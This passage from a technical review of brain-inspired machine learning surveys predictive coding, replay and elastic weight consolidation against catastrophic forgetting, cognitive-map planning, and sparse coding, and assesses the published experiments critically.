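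In the predictive coding network, the hidden activity first settles at ⅔. That is too low to predict the smell, so an error of +⅓ appears at the smell output, and the network strengthens that connection to compensate. After one update, the sound has fallen to 0.85 and the smell only to 0.97. The step is smaller, but the unintended fall in the smell is only about 17 per cent of the intended fall in the sound, compared with 56 per cent for backpropagation.

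Song and colleagues measure this with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the output error and the change in the output. A value of 1 means the output moves straight towards the target. For very small steps, the bear's network has a target alignment of 0.89 under backpropagation and 0.99 under predictive coding. In random linear networks of up to 25 layers, backpropagation's alignment fell with depth, while predictive coding's stayed much higher.

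They then tested whether better alignment leads to better learning. Most of the tests used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes in ten categories, and a four-layer network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer:

- **Online learning.** The network updated its weights after every single image instead of averaging over a batch of 32. Predictive coding learned faster and reached a lower final error.
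- **Continual learning.** Training alternated between two sets of five categories, four updates at a time, for 84 updates. Predictive coding forgot less and relearned faster.
- **Small data.** Predictive coding did better when each category had few training images. In a separate test with 15 layers and 60 images per category, its error also fell faster.
- **Changing labels.** Every 64 passes through the data, the researchers shuffled the meanings of five of the ten outputs. This produced a particularly large advantage for predictive coding.

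It also did better on three classic control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, and in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

These tests compare learning rules better than most in this field. A predictive coding network and an ordinary one with the same weights give the same answers when the output is free, so only the training differed, and Song and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method. However, they did not match the amount of computation. Predictive coding needed fewer examples but more computation on each, because settling usually took about 60 steps per update. The networks were also deliberately small. Song and colleagues explain that large ones exceed 95 per cent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST whatever the learning rule, which leaves no room for a difference. That is a sensible reason, but it means the advantage appeared where an engineer could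 have removed much of the problem by adding neurons.

The paper also compares the method with data from people. In one experiment, participants learned to compensate for a push on a stick, with the background colour indicating the direction. Feedback that matched one colour taught them about that colour even when it wasn't on the screen. The researchers fitted a minimal predictive coding network and a backpropagation network of the same shape to the data, and only the predictive coding network reproduced this effect. This is evidence that predictive coding resembles human learning, whether or not it is useful in machines.

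Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, explained why the alignment is better in linear networks. Under backpropagation, the later weights stretch the output error in some directions and shrink it in others before it affects the output again. Settling largely corrects this distortion. The correction is complete if a measure of activity is the same in every layer, and giving each layer its own learning rate can meet this condition for a single example. In the bear's network, making the output layer learn 1.5 times as fast would remove the side effect on the smell, at least for very small steps.

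They predict the largest gains in deep, narrow networks and in networks that are already partly trained, because backpropagation distorts the error most in these cases. Predictive coding learned from fewer examples than backpropagation in linear networks with 20 neurons per layer and one to eight hidden layers, after a search over 100 learning rates. They report the same pattern on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, but describe their evidence for nonlinear networks as preliminary.

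Their analysis also makes it less clear that the brain-derived part is what matters. Perfect alignment is equivalent to following the natural gradient, a method from statistics that rescales each step to account for how the weights interact. Engineers have known about natural gradients since the 1990s and can approximate them with little computation. Researchers should compare predictive coding with one of these approximations, as well as with ordinary gradient descent, to find out whether it offers anything new.

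### What happens in deeper networks

*Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gave the field its first broad set of common tests and compared standard predictive coding with several variants. One family of variants nudges the output towards or away from the target instead of fixing it at the target value. Another variant, incremental predictive coding, updates the weights at every settling step.

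The methods performed about equally well on easy tasks. With three hidden layers, the best predictive coding variant scored 89.9 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and backpropagation scored 89.5. The table shows the results for deeper convolutional networks. Each figure is the percentage of test images classified correctly, using whichever of two loss functions worked better.

| Network | CIFAR-10: backprop | Standard PC | Best PC variant | Tiny ImageNet: backprop | Standard PC | Best PC variant |
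|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 5 layers | 89.4 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 44.9 | 41.3 | 46.4 |
| VGG, 7 layers | 89.9 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 46.1 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| VGG, 9 layers | 90.0 | 78.1 | 87.2 | 45.7 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 93.2 | 53.7 | 70.4 | 58.0 | 14.2 | 16.0 |

On CIFAR-10, backpropagation performed better as networks got deeper, while predictive coding performed worse. The "best variant" columns slightly overstate predictive coding's performance because they report the best of several methods, chosen after the results were known. Standard predictive coding, the method Song and colleagues mostly tested, shows no general advantage even in the five-layer network. The gains they found seem to depend on conditions such as single-image updates and scarce data, and do not carry over to ordinary training.

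In predictive coding, the learning signal fades as it travels back through the network. All the error starts at the output and has to spread to earlier layers as the activities settle. In a three-layer network with a small settling step, Pinchetti and colleagues found about a million times less energy in the first hidden layer than in the last. Larger steps spread the energy evenly but lowered accuracy.

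*μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) identifies two reasons why deep predictive coding networks are hard to train. The energy is steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so settling takes very many steps. The activities at the start of settling can also shrink towards zero or grow uncontrollably across layers. The paper's method, also called μPC, fixes only the second problem. It uses scaling factors that other researchers had derived for backpropagation, which divide the signal from each hidden layer by the square root of the product of the network's width and depth.

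This was enough to train networks with 128 layers. They reached about 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST after five passes through the data and about 89 per cent on Fashion-MNIST in fewer than 15, with as many settling steps as hidden layers. Learning rates tuned on a small network also worked on larger ones, which saves a lot of computation. But a network with three hidden layers scores about as well on both datasets, so the experiment shows that predictive coding can train a 128-layer network, but not that the extra layers improve its accuracy.

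Other fixes shorten the path that errors travel. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, connect selected layers directly to the output error and train networks of up to 128 layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Cédric Goemaere and colleagues rewrite the settling phase to adjust the errors instead of the activities, which avoids the decay. Their method uses backpropagation to speed up settling, so it is useful for simulating predictive coding on a computer but awkward as a replacement for backpropagation.

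Harder images remain a problem. In May 2026 Seely and Gould, researchers at Sakana AI, introduced augmented Lagrangian predictive coding. It gives every neuron a second quantity, called a multiplier. As the network settles, the multiplier adds up the neuron's prediction errors and pushes the neuron's activity back towards its forward-pass value. In the chain with weights 1 and 2, the hidden activity first rises and then returns to 1, while the multiplier settles at 4. The weight changes are then 4 and 2, the same as in backpropagation.

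Seely and Gould proved that this happens in linear networks with suitable step sizes. In nonlinear fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the new method matched backpropagation at every width and depth they tried, up to 128 layers, when the number of settling steps was twice the depth. For example, in a network with 64 layers of 32 neurons, accuracy after one pass through Fashion-MNIST was 61.7 per cent with standard predictive coding, 75.2 with the new method and 76.2 with backpropagation.

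They also trained an 18-layer ResNet with each method for 50 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, backpropagation scored 90.4 per cent, standard predictive coding 55.9 and the new method 74.2. On Tiny ImageNet, the scores were 44.9, 12.0 and 19.7. The multipliers closed about half of the gap between standard predictive coding and backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and a quarter on Tiny ImageNet, using 96 settling steps and twice the memory for activities. Incremental predictive coding had already reached 70.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 in the 2024 benchmark. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the best result from a local learning rule on this network has probably not improved much.

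### The dilemma

The augmented method does better because its weight changes are closer to backpropagation's. Seely and Gould acknowledge that the method loses prospective configuration once it has fully settled. By then the hidden activity has returned to its starting state, so there is no anticipated new state for the weights to make permanent.

In *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) studied linear networks whose activities have fully settled. They looked for ways to scale the weights and learning rates so that training stays stable as the network grows and every layer still learns. They proved that, within the broad family of scalings they considered, those that work for predictive coding are exactly those that work for backpropagation. With those scalings,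 the two methods' weight changes become identical as the ratio of depth to width approaches zero.

The earlier example shows why, because its energy was the loss divided by 5, which is one plus the square of the output weight. Stable scaling makes a wide network's effective output weights so small that their squares sum to nearly zero. The divisor therefore approaches 1, and minimising the energy becomes the same as minimising the loss. The remaining difference is roughly proportional to depth divided by width.

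Nonlinear networks behaved similarly. Convolutional networks on ImageNet and small transformers on Shakespeare's text changed their weights in almost the same direction as backpropagation would, as long as the networks were much wider than deep and their activity had settled. Innocenti and colleagues trained each network for only 100 steps, partly because the deepest took up to 100,000 settling steps to converge. The results are good evidence about individual updates, but nobody has yet trained a large model to completion this way.

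Predictive coding differs most from backpropagation in deep, narrow networks. Oliviers and colleagues expect it to have an advantage in these networks, but they are also the hardest to train with it. The difference disappears in wide networks, where stable scaling works well. Large language models are usually at least ten times as wide as they are deep, so predictive coding may offer them no gain in learning efficiency.

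The dilemma could turn out to be less strict. Innocenti and colleagues note that scalings outside their family might be stable and still differ from backpropagation. The 128-layer networks in the μPC experiments were only four times as wide as deep, and they trained well some distance from the regime where the methods coincide. The experiments did not test whether these networks kept any advantage in learning from few examples. Seely and Gould also let the multipliers leak away over time, which produces methods between the two extremes. At intermediate settings, networks kept most of the agreement with backpropagation and regained much of the target alignment, although the researchers measured this only before training.

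Neuroscientists have less reason to be disappointed. The cortex is much wider than it is deep, with about six layers and thousands of synapses per neuron. If predictive coding becomes backpropagation in such networks, it suggests how a brain could get the benefits of backpropagation with local signals, provided something keeps the forward and backward weights matched.

### Speed and hardware

Better software has brought predictive coding's computing requirements well below the 100-fold figure from 2020, but it is still slower than backpropagation on ordinary chips. Pinchetti and colleagues timed one pass through the training data on a graphics chip. Predictive coding took 1.9 seconds and backpropagation 1.8 with a small fully connected network, 5.3 and 1.6 with a five-layer convolutional network, and 55 and 7.6 with a seven-layer one on Tiny ImageNet.

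Some of this delay is unavoidable if signals can only pass between neighbours. In a chain of 256 units, an error at one end needs 255 rounds to reach the other. Prada and colleagues proved that the physical layout sets a minimum number of rounds for any local learning rule. For N units spread evenly over a flat surface, the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as the square root of N. They then laid a long chain along a Moore curve, a winding loop that visits every point of a grid, and added short connections between neighbouring points to give errors a shorter route. With 65,536 units, the computation still runs through 65,535 steps, but an error can reach every unit in 258. The largest such network they have trained has 256 units. Its accuracy was 97.6 per cent on MNIST and 88.1 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, about the same as that of a 128-layer network trained by backpropagation.

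Special hardware could do all the local updates at once. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) describes a digital design with a separate processing core for every neuron. Each core stores its own weights, so no data has to travel to and from a central memory. With n neurons per layer, one update takes a number of clock cycles proportional to n, compared with n² if the connections are handled one at a time. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, that is thousands of cycles instead of about a million.

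The claim in the title holds only under favourable assumptions. Graphics chips process many connections at once rather than one after another, and Oh reports no measured comparison with a graphics chip. A fairer baseline would run backpropagation on the same grid of cores, where it could also process each layer in parallel. Each update of this design performs only one step of incremental predictive coding, so it doesn't produce a settled gradient, and errors need many steps to cross a deep network. Oh tested learning in a Python simulation on five simple functions and measured the error on the training points. A small network of cores passed the standard checks on its chip layout, so the design looks buildable, but its speed advantage over existing hardware is still theoretical.

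Analogue circuits may be more promising, because their voltages could settle on their own, without step-by-step simulation. Song et al. and Innocenti et al. both see this as the most likely route to a real saving, though the 2026 theorem paper still lists it as an open question.

### Prediction as a training objective

Predictive coding has had more practical success as a training objective than as a learning rule. A network can learn to predict missing or future data while backpropagation does all the credit assignment. The data supply the right answers, so the network can learn from enormous amounts of unlabelled data. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. That objective owes more to Claude Shannon, who in 1951 asked people to guess the next letter of a passage, than to any finding about the cortex.

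**PredNet** is arguably the clearest borrowing from neuroscience. William Lotter, Gabriel Kreiman and David Cox introduced it in 2016 as a network that predicts the next frame of a video, with a layout based on the predictive coding theory of the cortex. Each layer predicts its own input and passes only the errors upwards, while recurrent connections carry predictions down. On video from a car-mounted camera, it predicted frames better than a conventional recurrent network did, and its internal activity helped to estimate the steering angle from few labelled examples.

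The comparison network differed in several respects, so the result can't be credited to the error signals alone. One internal comparison is more telling. A version trained to reduce errors in every layer, as the theory would suggest, predicted the next frame slightly worse than a version trained to reduce errors only in the image itself. (Other researchers have added predictive feedback to image classifiers to make them more robust, which is a different use of the idea.)

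Predicting every pixel also wastes effort on details such as the exact movement of leaves. **Contrastive predictive coding**, which Aäron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals at DeepMind introduced in 2018, avoids this by predicting a learned summary of the future. The network sees the true next segment among a set of wrong ones and has to give it the highest score. If s₀ is the score of the true segment, the loss is

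−log( exp(s₀) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ),

where the sum includes the true segment and the wrong ones. With scores of 2 for the true segment and 0 for each of two others, the true one gets a share of 79 per cent and the loss is 0.24.

On recorded speech, a simple classifier correctly identified 64.6 per cent of speech sounds using the learned summaries, compared with 39.7 per cent using standard hand-designed features. A fully supervised network reached 74.6 per cent. The paper cites the engineering tradition that began with Elias and the neuroscience of Rao and Ballard, but its network has no error neurons or settling phase. The method took from the brain the idea of predicting at a more abstract level, while the contrastive loss that made this work came from statistics and language modelling.

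Joint-embedding predictive models also train without wrong examples. Meta's **V-JEPA 2**, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. During training, it hides large parts of a clip. An encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and a predictor estimates the lists for the hidden parts. A slowly changing copy of the encoder produces the correct lists for comparison. Without some such precaution, the encoder could produce the same list for every input, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

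The 2024 paper on the first V-JEPA cites Rao and Ballard for the principle that good representations of neighbouring moments should predict one another. Its most relevant ablation compares similar networks trained to predict either pixels or learned features. Predicting features worked clearly better on one action-recognition test and only slightly better on another. This supports predicting at an abstract level, which is compatible with cortical theory but doesn't depend on it. Rao and Ballard's own model predicted raw image patches at its lowest level.

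Meta then trained a version of V-JEPA 2 on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the results of a robot arm's movements. The robot chose the actions whose predicted outcome came closest to a picture of the goal, and it could pick up and move objects in laboratories that did not appear in its training data. Planning one action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated video of each possible outcome. Not having to generate every pixel is a plausible reason for much of the difference in time, although the two systems also differed in size and training.

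## Hippocampal replay, synaptic consolidation and learning without forgetting

V-JEPA 2 and most language models learn from one large mixed dataset, and then their weights stay fixed. If training continues on new material alone, a network tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Animals seldom forget so abruptly. Neuroscience offers two explanations, that the brain replays old memories and that it protects the synapses that store them. Engineers have tried both, and replay has worked much better, although they arrived at it largely without help from neuroscience.

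### Why networks forget

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to a number, then trained it to add two. It soon got the first set of sums wrong. Both sets depended on the same weights, and training on the second set did not penalise mistakes on the first. Mixing the two sets prevents the problem, because the weights then have to suit both.

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly based their 1995 theory of complementary learning systems on this failure. According to the theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, can store an experience after a single exposure. Its patterns of activity overlap very little, so one memory hardly disturbs another. The cortex learns slowly, in overlapping patterns that capture what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later replays its memories, and the cortex learns each one gradually,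 mixed in with others.

In one of their examples, a network that had learned about birds and fish then had to learn about penguins, which are birds that swim and can't fly. Training on the penguin alone damaged what the network had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin with the old training examples, the network learned about it more slowly but forgot little.

The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "insights from the successes and failures of connectionist models", meaning neural networks, so AI partly inspired the theory that AI researchers now cite as inspiration for replay.

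Recordings from animals provide evidence of replay. In 1994, Wilson and McNaughton reported that place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire at a particular location, tended to fire together while a rat slept if they had fired together while it explored. The purpose of replay is less certain. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) links replay sequences to storing and recalling experiences, planning routes, and consolidating knowledge in the cortex.

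### Experience replay in reinforcement learning

In experience replay, a reinforcement-learning agent stores each step as a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. During training it draws old records at random and learns from them again.

Suppose an agent walks through rooms A, B and C and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. All its value estimates start at 0, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and each update fully replaces the old estimate with the new one. After one walk, only C has the right value, 1. Replaying the step from B to C gives B a value of 0.9, and then replaying the step from A to B gives A a value of 0.81. Without replay, the agent would have to walk the route twice more to learn these values.

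Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay in the early 1990s and described it in a 1992 paper on simulated agents that look for food and avoid enemies. He had practical reasons for reusing experiences. Using each one only once is wasteful, especially if it was rare or hard to obtain, and a network forgets situations that haven't come up for a while. The paper appeared before Wilson and McNaughton's recordings and before the theory of complementary learning systems.

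DeepMind made the connection to the brain later. Its first paper on learning Atari games, in 2013, credited Lin and presented replay as a way to break up correlations in the data. The 2015 version in *Nature* called the mechanism biologically inspired, and in 2017 Demis Hassabis and colleagues went further, saying that theories of the brain's memory systems had directly inspired it. Those theories can't have inspired Lin's invention, but they may have led DeepMind to use it, since Hassabis had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate.

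Whatever its origin, replay mattered a great deal. The 2015 paper includes an ablation on five games, with every other part of the agent left in place:

| Game | Score with replay | Score without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 10 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 142 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 2,868 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 1,003 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 373 |

This is among the clearest ablations of any brain-like component, but it doesn't show that the resemblance to the brain is what helps. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so an agent that learns from them in order keeps adjusting to whatever is on the screen. Sampling past steps at random prevents this. In 2016 DeepMind achieved the same stabilising effect without replay by running many copies of the agent in parallel and learning from all of them. The hippocampus also often replays experiences as ordered sequences, whereas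 DeepMind's agent drew single steps at random.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The other explanation from neuroscience concerns the synapses themselves. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow larger and stay that way for months, and erasing them makes the mouse lose the skill. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this into an algorithm called elastic weight consolidation. After the network has learned task A, training on task B minimises

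L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²,

where L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is a weight, θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A, Fᵢ is its importance to task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty behaves like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight.

For example, a single weight θ might have a best value of 0 for task A and a loss of (θ − 1)²/2 on task B, so training on task B alone would move it to 1. With λ = 1, the total loss is smallest at θ = 1/(1 + F), where F is the weight's importance to task A. An importance of 9 holds the weight at 0.1, while 0.1 lets it move to 0.91. If every weight had an importance of 1, they would all stop at 0.5, which suits neither task.

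Each weight's importance comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the probabilities the network gives to its answers. The idea of protecting important connections came from neuroscience, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty from Bayes' rule. They treated what the network learned from task A as prior knowledge about the weights, and approximated that knowledge as a bell curve around the weights' old values. They took this approximation from earlier work in statistics, and they cite a 2002 method that also used a quadratic penalty against forgetting.

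They first tested elastic weight consolidation on permuted MNIST, where each task uses the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a new fixed order. With ordinary training, the network forgot earlier tasks. A penalty that protected all weights equally preserved the first task but restricted the weights too much for the network to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned new tasks while retaining the old ones, so measuring each weight's importance helped. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original paper, confirmed that networks trained with the method forget much less than unprotected ones, though they learn new tasks slightly less well.

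Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained one agent on ten Atari games in turn. Each game was worth up to 1 point, with the full point given for playing at human level or better. Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never remained good at more than one game. With it, the agent learned several games but still scored less than ten separate networks would have. The penalty was also helped by a separate replay memory for each game, some game-specific settings in every layer, and a module that identified which game the agent was playing.

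In a further test, the team added noise only to combinations of weights that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information. This should have been harmless, but it hurt the agent's play as much as noise that was only scaled down for important weights. The method had underestimated how much some weights mattered.

### When nobody names the task

van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, showed how much the method's success depends on the test. They split the MNIST digits into five pairs, trained a network on one pair after another, and then asked it three kinds of question. In the easiest, the network knows which pair an image belongs to and only has to choose between, say, 0 and 1. In the next, it doesn't know the pair but only has to say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which amounts to even or odd. In the hardest, it has to name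 the digit.

They compared elastic weight consolidation with several forms of replay. Generative replay trains a second network to produce images like the old ones, and the main network learns from these alongside the new data. iCaRL instead stores real images (2,000 in this test) and also uses them to classify new ones. Learning without forgetting, which needs fewer resources, replays the *current* images with the labels the old network would have given them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across all five pairs.

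| Method | Pair known | Even or odd | Which digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
| Stored replay (iCaRL) | – | – | 94.6 |
| Training on all data together | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

A network that remembers only the last pair and answers 8 or 9 every time scores 20 per cent. Elastic weight consolidation was therefore no better than doing nothing on the hardest question. Too little tuning doesn't explain this, because van de Ven and Tolias searched a much wider range of penalty strengths than usual.

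A likely reason is that the network was never trained to distinguish a 0 from an 8. While it learned 0 and 1, the outputs for 8 and 9 weren't yet in use, so the weights leading to them had no importance for that task. Later training could then raise those outputs for every image without penalty. Replay avoids this by training the network on old and new digits together.

Elastic weight consolidation does better on permuted MNIST, the test in the original paper. It scored 94.3 per cent when the network only had to name the digit, against 78.5 per cent with no protection. When the network also had to identify which shuffle had been applied, the score fell to 25.0 per cent, compared with 92.2 per cent for generative replay.

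All the methods shared the same basic network, but the comparison isn't fully matched because those with replay trained on an extra 128 images at every step and generative replay needed a second network. Still, it's hard to see how more computation would have helped a penalty that made no difference. A better reason for caution is that handwritten digits are easy to generate, as van de Ven and Tolias acknowledge. If a generator produced poor images of more complicated scenes, training on them could pass the generator's errors to the main network.

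Their tests also assumed clear boundaries between tasks during training. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) extends the three scenarios to data that change gradually, which is closer to what an animal or a robot would face.

### Language models

Language models forget too, and when the old data are available, plain replay is still the simple baseline that other methods need to beat. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued training models with up to 10 billion weights on new text. They raised the learning rate again, then lowered it, and mixed in some of the old text. The resulting models matched the performance of models trained from scratch on all the data, but took much less computation. About 5 per cent old text was enough when the new data were also English, while switching from English to German required around 25 per cent.

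In a 2025 study of replay, Istabrak Abbes and colleagues trained Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text, in each of several languages. Spending extra computation on a little replay helped more than spending it on a larger model, but a lot of replay was a worse use of it. The only idea either study needed from the hippocampus was seeing old examples again, which any engineer who knew that mixing prevents forgetting could have had.

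Replaying stored examples is not always possible, because a company that adapts someone else's model often has no access to the original training data, and privacy rules may forbid keeping old data. A language model can instead generate its own practice text, a form of generative replay that needs no second network. In 2024 Jianheng Huang and colleagues found that rehearsing on such text worked about as well as rehearsing on stored examples, or better.

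Some alternatives need no old data. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reported a method that changes only the few memory entries most specific to the new facts. After a model learned new facts this way, its score on an older question-answering test fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when all the weights could change. The result supports the general idea behind elastic weight consolidation, that new learning should leave most old weights alone, but the two methods select what to change in different ways.

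**Nested Learning** (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) is Google's more explicitly brain-inspired approach. The paper compares today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones. A model can use what is in the current text, but doesn't store any of it in its permanent weights.

A transformer has only two speeds of memory. Attention takes in each new token immediately, while the feedforward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues replace the feedforward layers with a "continuum memory system", made of blocks that update at different intervals. For example, one block might update every 100 tokens and another every 10,000. The fast block adapts quickly but also forgets quickly, and the model can partly recover what it loses from the older knowledge kept in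 the slow block. Few blocks update at any moment, so the extra computation stays modest.

They justify these intervals by analogy with brain waves. They associate gamma waves, at 30 to 150 cycles a second, with the senses, and delta and theta waves, at 0.5 to 8 cycles a second, with memory consolidation. The analogy is loose because the frequency of a brain wave describes how often groups of neurons become active together, not how often their synapses change. Even the slowest of these waves repeats every two seconds, while memories consolidate over hours or longer.

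Behrouz and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of consolidation in the brain, a rapid kind that starts during or just after learning and a later kind that involves replay in the hippocampus. They model only the rapid kind, even though the later kind has the better record in machine learning and they say it may be even more crucial.

Their full model, Hope, combines the memory system with another component that learns to modify itself. They report promising results on learning new languages, adding new categories and answering questions about unfamiliar texts, though they don't claim to have solved forgetting. Hope differs from a transformer in too many ways to show what the timescales contribute. A variant called Hope-Attention is a better test because it keeps ordinary attention and changes only the feedforward layers. The best baseline would be the same variant with every block updating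 at one rate. Multiple timescales could well beat that baseline, since they improved the small puzzle model of Glass and colleagues.

**Sleep-inspired methods** have less evidence behind them. In 2022 Timothy Tadros and colleagues gave small image classifiers a sleep-like phase after each new task. The network received noise instead of images, its neurons fired in spikes, and a Hebbian rule adjusted the weights. This recovered part of the accuracy lost on earlier tasks without any stored images, but the network remained well below the accuracy of one trained on all the tasks together. Researchers have mostly tested such methods on small networks, so it isn't clear that they would help a large language model. Some methods named after sleep don't address forgetting. In "sleep-time compute", a 2025 technique from Letta and researchers at Berkeley, a language model draws inferences from a document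 before anyone asks a question, without changing its weights.

### Planning with a cognitive map

Replay in the hippocampus may also help animals plan. Before a rat sets off for a known goal, its place cells can fire in a sequence that traces a possible route there. *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model based on this finding. The model adds imagination and randomness to a planner that Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024) built on the same principles in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*.

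The model learns a map in which every situation is a point and every action is a step in some direction. Local learning rules adjust the map so that the current point plus the step comes close to the next point. To plan, the model does the following:

1. Subtract the current point from the goal to get the direction of travel.
2. Score each possible action by how well its step matches that direction, and add some random noise.
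3. Rule out impossible actions and pick the one with the highest score.
4. Imagine the result by adding the step to the current point, then repeat.

On a flat map with the goal 3 steps to the right and 1 step up, "right" scores 3 and "up" scores 1, so the model goes right unless the noise is large. Running the model again gives a different route. The model needs no retraining for a new goal, because the goal is used only in the subtraction.

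Lin and colleagues tested the model on three tasks. In the first, it simulated paths through a square arena, including a quarter it had never explored, and detoured around new obstacles. The paths look much like those decoded from rats, but the comparison is by eye.

The second task was to find the five shortest paths between two points in random networks of 32 to 160 nodes. The baselines were K\*, mA\* and BELA\*, search algorithms that always find the shortest paths. The Graz model's paths were close to the shortest in small networks and slightly worse in large ones. It visited far fewer nodes and needed almost no time to replan when the goal changed. However, it had already explored each network along 1,000 practice routes, while the search algorithms started from scratch each time. A fairer comparison would be with a method that also prepares in advance, such as storing the distance between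 every pair of nodes in a table. For 160 nodes, the table would have only 25,600 entries and would make replanning fast and exact, while the model's map uses 800,000 numbers just to represent the nodes.

The third task was a puzzle in which the model takes a silhouette apart into given blocks. The model learned from silhouettes made of five blocks and solved new ones made of eight. It beat random removal, the 2024 planner, a deep reinforcement-learning network and model predictive control, which plans several moves ahead, makes the first move and then plans again. Its lead was largest when each method had fewer than 20 attempts.

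Part of that success comes from a rule the researchers wrote by hand, which favours blocks that cover squares sticking out of the silhouette, since few blocks can fit there. Lin and colleagues say this preference improves performance substantially. They describe giving the reinforcement-learning and predictive-control baselines the same ban on impossible moves, but not this rule. Adding the rule to the random baseline would be an easy way to find out how much the learned map contributes.

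The energy claims also go beyond the measurements. Neuroscience News' *Brain-Inspired AI Uses Cognitive Maps*, which reprints the university's press release, states that the model uses significantly less energy than multi-layer networks or language models. The paper compares the number of nodes visited and the time taken to replan on an ordinary workstation. The model's simple local rules should suit low-power chips, but any energy saving would have to be measured on one. Wolfgang Maass, who leads the work in Graz, describes it as "still at a relatively early stage", and the team doesn't intend the model to compete with language models.

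## Sparse coding and the interpretation of neural networks

Sparse coding represents each input with a few active elements out of a large set. Neuroscientists proposed it to explain the edge-detecting neurons in V1, and engineers later used it to clean up and classify images. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used it to study the inner workings of language models, whereas most ideas borrowed from the brain are meant to improve a network's performance. A fair test of this use is whether it reveals something true about a network that a simpler method would have missed.

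### A dictionary for natural images

As *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* explains, Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons represent the world accurately while keeping as few of them active as possible. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), tested whether this principle was enough to produce the receptive fields of V1. They described a small patch of an image, x, as a sum of patterns from a dictionary. If dᵢ is a pattern and aᵢ its coefficient, one version of their objective is, apart from scaling,

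E = ½‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|.

The first term measures how much of the patch the sum fails to reproduce. The second penalises activity, weighted by λ. The absolute values in this term make the code sparse. One coefficient of 1 and two coefficients of 0.71 have the same sum of squares, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.42 respectively, so the penalty is smaller when the activity is concentrated in one pattern.

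Learning alternates between two steps. The model first finds the best coefficients for a patch with the dictionary of patterns fixed. It then changes each pattern slightly, in proportion to its coefficient times the part of the patch that is still unexplained.

The first step is easy if the dictionary is orthonormal, meaning that its patterns have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. Let bᵢ be the match between the patch and pattern i, which comes from multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the results. The best coefficient is

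aᵢ = sign(bᵢ) × max(|bᵢ| − λ, 0).

This soft threshold sets matches between −λ and λ to zero and moves the others towards zero by λ. With λ = 0.5, matches of 3, 0.4 and −1.2 become coefficients of 2.5, 0 and −0.7.

Overlapping patterns compete to explain the input. Suppose the patterns are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (2, 0). The matches are 2 and 1.6, so thresholding them separately would switch on both patterns. But once the first coefficient is 1.5, the unexplained part of the input is (0.5, 0). Its match with the second pattern is only 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the second coefficient settles at 0. Olshausen and Field pointed out that a network of neurons could carry out both this competition and the learning rule using local signals.

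They trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten nature photographs taken in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns looked like short edges, each with its own position, angle and scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. Principal components, which Oja's rule finds, instead spread across the whole patch, and most of them resemble no known cortical receptive field.

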